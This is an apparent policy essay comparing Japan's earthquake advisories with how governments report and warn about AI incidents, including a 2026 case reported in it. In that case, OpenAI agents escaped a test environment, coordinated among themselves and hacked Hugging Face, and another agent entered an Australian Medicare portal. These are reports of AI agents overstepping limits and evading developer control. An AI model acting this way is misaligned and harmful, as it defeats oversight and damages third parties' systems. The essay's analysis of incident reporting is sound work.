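The government revised its guidance between these advisories. In December 2024, a Cabinet Office review found that too few people had known about the Nankai system and that local governments and businesses had been unsure how to respond. The Cabinet Office promised prompt joint press conferences with the Japan Meteorological Agency, and graphics showing how an advisory week differs from an ordinary one. In its revised Nankai guideline of August 2025, the government explains the reasoning behind the system and asks residents,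 businesses and local governments to decide for themselves how to balance safety against normal activity. After the April 2026 case, the Cabinet Office took the same approach in its revised guideline for the northern advisories.

Letting residents decide which precautions to take is sensible, but the government should then tell them the probability, because nobody can weigh a precaution against "relatively higher than usual."

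### Words, numbers and "times higher"

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked volunteers to put numbers on sentences from climate reports. The panel defines "very unlikely" as a chance below 10% and "very likely" as one above 90%. Volunteers chose figures much closer to 50%, even when they could consult the definitions. Their estimates were more accurate when the sentences themselves included the numbers. This suggests that describing a 1% risk only as "very unlikely" would lead many people to overestimate it, even if a glossary defined the term elsewhere.

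"Times higher" can make a small change in risk sound large. *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (Akl et al., 2011) reviewed 35 studies of how people read health statistics. Readers found a treatment more effective and more persuasive when they saw the relative change in risk instead of the absolute one. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) describes a 1995 warning by British regulators that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000, but many women stopped taking the pill, and an estimated 13,000 additional abortions followed.

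Osaka Prefecture's prepared text for the higher Nankai alert tells residents that a large earthquake is about a hundred times more likely than usual and could come at any time. The usual chance is 0.089% in a week, so the alert implies a chance of roughly 9%. That chance justifies evacuating the most exposed places, but residents should know before they leave home that about ten out of 11 such evacuations would end without a great earthquake.

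The message should still include the comparison with normal, but in second place. Without it, a resident can't tell whether 0.4% is unusual or normal for a dangerous coast. Both figures should cover the same length of time and take the same form, such as 1 in 250 this week against 1 in 1,100 in an ordinary week.

None of this research involved a real earthquake advisory, but it is consistent with what happened in Japan. The official headline there described the risk in words, the number circulated separately, and during the advisory about 30% of people expected a large earthquake.

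### How sure the forecasters are

A single percentage can also look more reliable than it is. Marzocchi and Montanari (2026) give the example of a 15% chance. The reader can't tell from the number whether it comes from a large or small dataset, or whether it is an average of models that disagree widely.

The Nankai figure rests on six cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15% to 0.9%, the standard 95% range for a count of six. That range accounts only for chance, not for the doubt that Toda and colleagues raised about the location. It would still be useful to residents, because every value in it is far below 50%, and the agency could state it in one sentence.

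### Period, size and place

According to a Cabinet Office presentation on the response, the special call for vigilance ended at 5:00 p.m. on August 15, a week after it began. An end date lets hotels reopen and keeps people from starting to ignore the advisory. But the danger declines steadily from the start, and Toda and colleagues note that it doesn't suddenly drop after a week.

The aftershock formula shows roughly how fast the danger fades, although its constants come from California. More than half of the added danger between the advisory and the end of the week falls within 24 hours of the first earthquake, and only about a fifth is left after three days. Ohtani and Hayashi found that just over half of respondents had stopped feeling any sense of crisis within three days, and took this as a sign of indifference. It could equally be a reasonable response to the fading danger.

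A message should therefore give the end date and say that the risk is highest in the first days. The Earthquake Research Committee's *Evaluation of Earthquake Offshore East of Aomori Prefecture on December 8, 2025* (2025) advised caution for about a week and noted that strong shaking often comes within two or three days. According to Jiji Press' *Japanese Public Urged to Stay Vigilant after Quake Advisory Ends* (2025), the government still asked people to stay prepared when that advisory expired, making clear that its end did not guarantee safety.

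A probability means nothing without the size of the event it refers to, as California's wrong notice showed. The northern advisory was about earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, but smaller ones are more likely and can still do harm. On December 12, 2025, three days into the advisory, a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck the area (Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, 2025). A resident who had heard the 1% figure but not the magnitude might have wrongly concluded that the forecast had failed, or that the predicted earthquake had come and the danger was over.

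An advisory for one region should add that the usual risk continues everywhere else. Megumi Sugimoto, a researcher at Osaka University, worries that the emphasis on the Nankai Trough makes other regions seem safe (Dengler 2024, *Japan's megaquake alert is over*). The Noto earthquake killed hundreds of people on the opposite coast seven months before the Nankai advisory.

### Instructions and updates

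About 40% of Ohtani and Hayashi's respondents wanted to know what specific actions to take. The official advice was to "reconfirm" everyday preparations, which doesn't help households that have never made any. Ohtani and Hayashi suggest asking people to strengthen their preparations as much as they can without disrupting daily life. They would also drop "megaquake" from the advisory's name because it sounds like a prediction. Their wording is better, but it still needs two or three examples, starting with where to sleep and which way to run from a tsunami.

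The agency promised an update every evening until August 15, according to Jiji Press' *「地震への備え、再確認を」 15日まで毎日状況説明* (2024). A schedule like this gives people a source of information other than rumor. On August 12, experts announced that they had found no abnormal activity pointing to a megaquake. Kuroshio, a town where the tsunami could reach 34 meters, had opened 30 shelters and kept only two open after that announcement. But the original 0.4% had not depended on seeing abnormal activity. The danger had fallen by then mainly because four days had passed, and an update that gave the new probability would have made this clear.

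### Aftershock forecasts as a model

The United States and New Zealand already publish earthquake forecasts that contain most of these parts. The US Geological Survey has issued them for California since 1989 and for the whole country since 2018. New Zealand has issued them since a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in 2010, and has put much effort into testing the wording with the people who use the forecasts, according to Mizrahi and colleagues.

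A US Geological Survey aftershock forecast opens with a short summary and safety advice. A table then gives the chance of at least one earthquake above each of several magnitudes over the next day, week, month and year, along with the range of how many to expect. It also gives the chance of an earthquake larger than the first. The survey recalculates the table as the sequence develops. New Zealand's GeoNet service publishes similar tables, and after the 2016 Kaikōura earthquake it added a few written scenarios, each with a verbal label and a percentage. The scenarios help readers who wouldn't study a table, while engineers can still find the specific figures they need in the tables.

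Both formats suit a period when some aftershocks are almost certain. A low-probability advisory has only one main number, so it can be shorter. The Nankai advisory might have read:

> A magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off Miyazaki at 4:42 p.m. today. The chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more along the Nankai Trough before 5 p.m. on August 15 is about 1 in 250. In an ordinary week it is about 1 in 1,100. We based our estimate on a small number of past cases, and the true chance could be as low as 1 in 650 or as high as 1 in 110. The danger is greatest in the next few days. Smaller earthquakes are much more likely and can also cause damage. Sleep away from heavy furniture, and keep shoes and medicine by the bed. If you are near the coast and feel strong shaking, go to high ground at once. You do not need to cancel work or travel. We will publish a new estimate at 5 p.m. tomorrow.

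Mizrahi and colleagues consulted 20 forecasting experts, who agreed that forecasters should develop such messages with their users. This message would need the same testing before anyone relied on it.

### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

Dengler asks how many alerts a government can issue without a larger earthquake before people start to ignore them. If each advisory has a 1% chance of being followed by a great earthquake, the government would have to issue 69 to have an even chance that at least one was. If people lose patience after repeated weeks without an earthquake, the system will fail long before it proves useful.

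Studies of tornado warnings give some reason to worry about false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm rates and found that expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the rate was one standard deviation higher. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But residents' impressions of how often warnings were false didn't match their county's record, so it is unclear how the false alarms affected them.

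Hurricane evacuations suggest that a false alarm need not make people ignore the next warning. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, studied coastal residents in the Carolinas who faced two hurricanes in the summer of 1996. An unnecessary evacuation order for the first had little effect on whether people left for the second. Hurricanes are visible on television for days, so residents could see why the order had seemed reasonable. People have no similar images to help them judge an earthquake advisory afterward.

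The Japanese evidence is mixed. After the 2024 advisory, fewer people than in 2023 said they would take most of the precautions on Ohtani and Hayashi's list next time, whatever the stated probability. The exception was checking an emergency bag, which more people said they would do. But at low probabilities, the share who said they would do nothing fell by nearly ten points. More than 70% wanted the agency to keep issuing advisories. These answers describe intentions, and people predict their own behavior poorly. Repeating the survey in northern Japan, which had two advisories in less than five months, would be a better test.

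*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) suggests that stating the probability in a warning can improve people's decisions. Participants in the experiment used a series of forecasts to decide whether to salt roads against ice. More false alarms made them trust the advice less and make worse decisions. Giving them the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than modestly reducing the number of false alarms did.

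Stating the odds as "1 in 250" tells people that a quiet week is the most likely outcome. If they hear only "megaquake advisory", they may feel misled when the week passes quietly. The agency could reinforce the odds in its final update by reporting that no great earthquake came, that it had expected this in 249 cases out of 250, and that it would issue the same advisory again on the same evidence.

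## Which public bodies can warn about AI risks today?

The Japan Meteorological Agency can give residents odds of 1 in 250 because seismometers record every sizable shock, an expert panel meets within the hour, and the government has made the agency responsible for announcing the result. No public body has all three for AI. California and the European Union require developers to report certain incidents but don't require officials to tell the public about them. The American and British testing institutes can publish what they find, but they depend on developers for access. The clearest official warnings in the autumn of 2026 came from cybersecurity agencies.

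| Body | What it receives | How fast | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports from developers and the public; confidential risk summaries from large developers | 15 days for developers' incident reports; usually every three months for summaries | An anonymized annual report to lawmakers, from 2027 |
| New York Department of Financial Services | Incident reports from large developers, from 2027 | 72 hours | An annual report |
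| EU AI Office | Alerts from its scientific panel; incident reports from developers | No deadline for alerts; "without undue delay" for incidents | Nothing, unless officials choose to publish |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Access that developers agree to give | No deadline | Evaluations it chooses to publish |
| UK AI Security Institute | Access that developers agree to give | No deadline | Research it chooses to publish |
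| UK National Cyber Security Centre and FBI | Reports of attacks, and their own investigations | Varies | Warnings, when they choose to issue them |

### What California's emergency office learns, and when

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which issues the state's earthquake advisories, also receives its AI incident reports. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The legal text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the reporting form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved a model the company was using internally. The form need not include an estimate of how likely something worse is, much as if an earthquake report gave a shock's time and size but not the chance of a larger one.

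If such an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be a police force or a public safety agency instead of Cal OES. But this rule covers only critical safety incidents, and all but one of the types listed in the law require that harm has already occurred. A developer that finds a model about to cause its first injury could argue that the 24-hour rule doesn't apply yet.

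Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* explains that a developer is "large" if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers usually send the summaries every three months, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, though a company may set another reasonable schedule. Because the summaries look ahead, they are the closest thing California has to an AI forecast. They are also the documents California guards most closely, since Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

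Cal OES and the state attorney general may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the list of recipients does not include the public. Before sharing a report, they must strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity or national security. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report for the Legislature and the governor with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The annual report must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, which could exclude the incidents that residents would most want to know about.

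Suppose a model escapes its developer's control in February 2027 and someone is injured. The developer has 15 days to report it, but the first official account guaranteed by law might not appear until January 2028, and it would not name the company. The weeklong earthquake advisory of 2016 would have expired before the developer's report was due. AI risks may last longer than the risk of aftershocks, because a flaw in a model remains until someone fixes it, but people who might be affected could still wait most of a year for an official explanation.

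SB 53's reporting rules don't forbid Cal OES to warn the public sooner. The exemption from the public records law lets the office refuse a request for the documents, but it doesn't prevent officials from saying in their own words that a danger has increased, as they have for earthquakes since 1985. However, they have a written plan for when to consider an earthquake advisory and whom to consult, and SB 53 doesn't provide one for AI.

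It also doesn't create an AI version of the earthquake council. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom appointed four experts to advise on AI safety (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). They are Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsom asked them to help recommend changes to the law, but they are not on call to judge whether a new incident has made a catastrophe more likely.

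*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, identifies how incident reports are sorted as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It describes SB 53's aim as generating evidence for future policies, and concludes that the state must ensure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Gathering evidence for future policies is a sound aim for a legislature, which can wait a year for evidence before it votes, but someone deciding whether to warn the public this week needs an assessment much sooner. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined Cal OES, and the report's advisory group included Mark Ghilarducci, who ran the office when it published the wrong earthquake magnitude in 2016.

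California could lose the reports it now receives. SB 53 allows Cal OES to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own incident reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to the state. If Cal OES approved one that didn't, it might first learn about an escaped model in San Francisco from the federal government or the press.

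### Why the July break-in did not count

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the break-in triggered no disclosure rule and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California considered that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

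An analysis for the California State Assembly and the explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* between them describe four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
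- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model behaves deceptively in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

The break-in injured nobody, and its damage was far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, so it doesn't fit the first three categories. The deception category is a closer fit, because agents that leave a test environment have got around their developer's controls. But getting around controls is not always deception, and the law also requires an increase in catastrophic risk. The developer, which has an obvious interest in the answer, is the first to judge whether that risk has increased.

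Seismologists record earthquakes that hurt nobody because small earthquakes change the probability of large ones. If California applied SB 53's injury test to earthquakes, nobody would have had to report the 2016 swarm. An AI escape that does little damage may be the equivalent of a small earthquake, but researchers would need records of many escapes to learn how often a minor one precedes something worse. The injury test makes those records harder to build because it leaves out minor escapes.

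OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposal would require developers to watch for model behavior that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover another incident like the one at Hugging Face and, because of the word "could", some near misses. It would not cover a model that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring without touching anyone else's computers, though that could be more worrying.

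On September 18, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes, including a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents." The agencies' recommendations include wider incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Legislators have not yet changed the definition. Governor Newsom also signed two laws in September that set standards for outside auditors of AI models. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) notes that neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

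A wider definition would bring in many more reports, most of them about events that cause no harm. The state should want these reports, provided that somebody qualified reads them. Without a panel to assess them, Cal OES would accumulate reports of AI near misses but have no way to tell whether they indicated a higher risk.

For now, the California official with the most power to obtain information is the attorney general, Rob Bonta. His office opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and later subpoenaed details about the security of its models and the risks they pose, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On November 16 he sued the company. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, quotes his claim that poor security practices made the July break-in "entirely foreseeable." Bonta can make information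 public by putting it in a complaint, but he filed this one almost four months after the break-in. It also presents only one side's argument about who was to blame, so it is a poor guide to the danger in December.

### New York's shorter deadline

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's is the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Her office announced that large developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The act creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which will publish annual reports. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it could not have applied to the July break-in.

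The legislature's original version, passed in June 2025, had a better definition of an incident. It covered certain events, such as a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of its controls, if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm." An event could therefore be reportable even if it hurt nobody. Before Hochul signed the act, she and legislative leaders agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

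New York requires reports within three days, a fifth of the time California allows, which helps if the state intends to act on them. But the shorter deadline does little to warn the public sooner, because the office that receives the reports publishes only once a year.

### How the EU's qualified alert works

On June 1, 2026, the European Commission appointed 60 independent AI experts to a scientific panel for two-year terms. Their experience covers frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). They advise national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

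The panel can also send the AI Office a qualified alert. The European Commission's *Article 90*, from its online guide to the AI Act, gives the grounds, the contents and the Commission's possible responses. An alert goes through four steps:

1. The panel finds "reason to suspect" either that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions of Article 51. That article defines models with systemic risk, and it presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.
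2. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes if all 60 members take part.
3. The panel writes the alert. It must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a point of contact at the model's developer. It can include information that the panel gathered on its own initiative.
4. The AI Office informs the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, and may then investigate. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

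The Commission "may" do these things, but Article 90 neither obliges it to act on an alert nor sets a deadline.

The standard for sending an alert is fairly low. Panel members need only a reason to suspect a risk, and the AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a 1% chance of an enormous disaster could qualify. The risk must also be "concrete" and "identifiable", which is harder to show. An alert about a particular model that had repeatedly broken out of its test environment would probably meet this requirement. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade probably would not, because it concerns the whole technology rather than a single model. The panel can therefore alert the AI Office that one product is dangerous, but the procedure is poorly suited to warnings about a general rise in danger across several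 companies.

Article 90 also doesn't require the panel or the Commission to announce an alert, so Europeans can't take public silence as evidence that the panel has seen nothing worrying. If the AI Office summarized an alert wrongly or did nothing about it, the article would give the panel no formal way to tell anyone outside the Commission and the member states. This resembles the arrangement that failed in California in 2016, when the scientists had the right figure but no channel to the public.

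Unlike California's earthquake council, the EU panel can raise an alert without waiting for an official's request. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer on its behalf, though the Commission decides whether the request is justified.

In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets more specific deadlines. A developer that follows the code has five days to send a first report about a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, even if no one has been injured. The code would therefore have suited the July break-in better than SB 53 did. These reports also go to officials, and the code doesn't require the AI Office to publish them.

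### The federal government's voluntary system

The US federal government has no law like SB 53. Its main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which examines models under voluntary agreements with developers. These agreements can give its staff early access to a model, but CAISI can't order a company to hand one over or to report an incident.

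CAISI can publish its findings, and has published blunt ones. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) reported that agents built on the Chinese company's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation because the company's models are free to download. An equally harsh report on an American developer would put at risk the cooperation that CAISI's other work depends on.

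The White House has also chosen a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Duball calls the accord a self-regulatory framework. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Auditors may well find things the public ought to know, but neither deadline concerns what they or the government will publish.

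A federal warning would also face a political obstacle. Trump has called talk of AI risks a hoax, according to *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026). A CAISI scientist who concluded that a catastrophe had become more likely would have to contradict the president to say so. CAISI also has little protection from the politicians above it. In June 2025 the commerce secretary dropped "safety" from its name and gave it a new mission. An independent panel like the one the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting recommended for Italy would be at least as useful in Washington.

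### Britain's institute and its minister

The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, also without giving it legal power to demand access to models. Developers let its researchers test many models before release, and the institute publishes much of what it learns. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) said that models' success rate on tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

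The 60% figure measures how often models passed simplified tests in a controlled setting. It is weak evidence of how often a model would try to copy itself outside that setting, or do so without being stopped. A newspaper that reported a 60% chance of self-copying AI would make the same kind of mistake as Cal OES did in 2016, attaching a correct percentage to the wrong event. The rise in the pass rate is still useful evidence about the hazard, because a model that fails every such test is unlikely to keep itself running outside its developer's computers.

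In September 2026, a politician, AI minister Kanishka Narayan, gave Britain's most prominent official assessment. He told Fortune that people should take the labs' worried employees seriously, that the risks "have only grown," and that testing was "clearly insufficient." He was most concerned about cyberattacks. He also mentioned biochemical risks and models that go beyond what people ask them to do, but said that treating these as a threat to humanity's existence required some large logical leaps.

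Narayan's statement was a warning, since he told the public that the danger had increased. He didn't say by how much or over what period, and listeners couldn't tell which parts came from the institute's tests and which were his own opinion. His doubts about extinction may be right, but if the danger of extinction has grown, they could falsely reassure people, as the statements in L'Aquila did. The institute could make false reassurance less likely by publishing its own assessment before a minister speaks, with a probability if its scientists can defend one.

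### China and the international panels

Chinese law puts some of the duty to report on the victims of an attack. Since November 2025, network operators in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, or within one hour if they affect critical infrastructure. A Chinese equivalent of Hugging Face would therefore have to report a serious break-in even if it didn't know that AI agents were responsible. The public would still depend on the Chinese authorities to pass the news on. American states could borrow the idea of having victims report, because a developer may be the last to notice what its agents are doing on someone else's computers.

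Most other governments are less equipped to warn about AI risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. At most seven countries (fewer than 30%) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Some governments may have secret arrangements, but these are of little use to a developer or citizen who wants to report something.

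Two international groups of scientists assess AI risks. One, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. Its second edition came out in February 2026. The other is a United Nations scientific panel of 40 members, whose main task is an annual report. Both groups can explain what researchers know about the general danger and where they disagree, but neither has a duty officer who could convene the members and publish an assessment within a day.

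### Agencies that already warn the public

Cybersecurity agencies routinely warn the public, and in the autumn of 2026 several of their warnings were about AI. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026). The agency said these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of those it had seen. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (Newsweek, 2026).

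The British warning contains much of what a resident needed from the Nankai advisory. It states what has changed and since when, how the attacks differ from earlier ones, and that ordinary precautions work. It doesn't give the chance that a particular organization will be attacked, before or after the rise, so a hospital can't use it to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss. That matters less than it did in Japan, because installing security updates and backing up records are worthwhile even when attacks are few, just as bolting bookcases to the wall is always worthwhile in a home on an active fault.

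These agencies have a much easier job than anyone who wants to warn of an AI catastrophe. Cyberattacks are common enough to count, so an agency can see a rise in its own records within weeks. Its staff already know the people who run hospitals and power grids and can tell them what to do. An agency can also describe a method of attack without accusing any AI developer of negligence or revealing its trade secrets. The agencies therefore meet most of the conditions that scientists at the Japan Meteorological Agency set for anyone who issues forecasts.

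They could also cover some dangers that begin with a loss of control. The Hugging Face break-in was a cyberattack, even though no human had chosen the target, and other platforms needed to know how the agents got in. If a similar break-in endangered lives, SB 53's 24-hour rule would allow the developer to report it to a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction, which could be the FBI. The FBI can warn the public without waiting for an annual report, and it could publish the method of attack and the necessary repairs within a day. But it has no panel to estimate whether the escape had also made a much larger disaster more likely, so someone else would have to provide that part of the warning.

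## What happens when AI companies, evaluators and employees give the warning?

The FBI can publish only what it has found or been told, and most evidence of dangerous AI behavior starts inside a few companies. A developer holds the records of what its models did, and outside evaluators see the records it agrees to show them. Employees see things that neither the company nor the evaluators publish, but talking about them can end a career. People in all three positions warned the public in 2026.

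### What an outside evaluator may publish

In late July, OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers investigate how its agents had come to break into Hugging Face. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third from Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep AI systems under control. They worked at OpenAI for six days, spread over three visits. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

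- The researchers would answer seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI added one of them, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behavior.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms.
- A statement at the top would tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe.

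According to that statement, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, apart from cuts noted in the text. This arrangement is clever because readers learn whether the cuts mattered without learning what they were. But it works only if evaluators are willing to publish an unfavorable statement about a company they hope to work with again.

The researchers were frank about that pressure. They wrote that some of their judgment calls were influenced by the risk that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, although they stood by their conclusions. They also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to comments from OpenAI. Emphasis and tone matter a lot in a warning, as the officials' statements in L'Aquila showed.

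The agreed scope limited the investigation more seriously than the cuts did. It excluded whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Without examining those questions, the investigation could not show whether a more serious incident had become more likely.

METR had proposed broader investigations, The Decoder reported, in which independent researchers would trace such behavior to its causes in training and judge whether a developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested that narrower ones could give the public basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was narrower. Six weeks after the attack, the public learned from it that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating,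 and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The researchers also got better evidence by complaining. OpenAI first gave them about 285 agent records that it had selected. After they noted in a draft that these records had gaps, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200, chosen by a simpler and broader search. Three people could not read that many, so they relied on an OpenAI model to analyze most of the records, and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

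Air crash investigators have a stronger position than METR had. The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records. It lets the aircraft's manufacturer help gather the facts but keeps the company out of the analysis and writing. METR could only ask for records, and the company under investigation reviewed METR's text.

### Who told whom about the Hugging Face break-in

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI, in its technical report on the incident.

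| Date in 2026 | Who learned or told what |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI's responders, who trace the activity to a test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 5 | After another alert, responders find that agents have taken over an internal system, and shut that system down. |
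| July 6–7 | OpenAI tells the software's maker about the flaw. Testing resumes the next day. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face tells the public that an AI agent system has attacked it. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to suspect its own agents, and it tells Hugging Face. |
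| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |
| August 26 | METR publishes its account. |

OpenAI told the public within about a day of making the connection, much faster than California's 15-day limit, which did not apply. But the victim, Hugging Face, had already announced the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), so OpenAI could hardly have kept the connection secret for long.

The earlier delay did more harm. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs three times before the attack and treated them as technical faults. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand what the messages between agents meant. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." The signs were detected, but nobody was responsible for judging whether, like small earthquakes, they made a larger event more likely.

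The headline of the first public notice, from OpenAI (2026), described the two companies as partners addressing a security incident, but the text said plainly that OpenAI's models were responsible. Three days later, executives at other AI companies were demanding more detail, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was ongoing.

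On July 28, OpenAI added that its review "to date" had found nothing else as severe or as large. Although it also disclosed a few smaller cases, many readers would have concluded that the worst was known before OpenAI had finished reviewing its old records.

Other companies made similar disclosures. Within days, Anthropic said that three of its models had broken into three other organizations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in early August, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). The timing suggests that one company's admission makes it easier or more urgent for its rivals to look for and publish their own cases.

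Officials then made their own mistake. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says the model was an internal prototype that it never meant to release. The difference matters for judging the danger because it shows that a model can do harm before its developer offers it to customers.

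### Who told whom about the Medicare breach

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Most of these dates come from documents that a minister released to parliament in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarizes.

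| Date in 2026 | Who learned or told what |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal. |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing old training and test runs. |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. |
| September 11 | Agency staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
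| September 15 | They confirm the weakness that OpenAI described. |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator hear of it. |
| September 23 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public, at the United Nations in New York. |
| September 28 | OpenAI publishes an apology. |
| October 6 | An OpenAI executive answers questions from Australian lawmakers. |

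The public learned of the breach more than three months after it happened. OpenAI apparently did not know about it for much of that time, but then knew for at least 29 days before sending the email. The Australian government took about two more weeks to announce the breach. The documents show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce it before they were ready.

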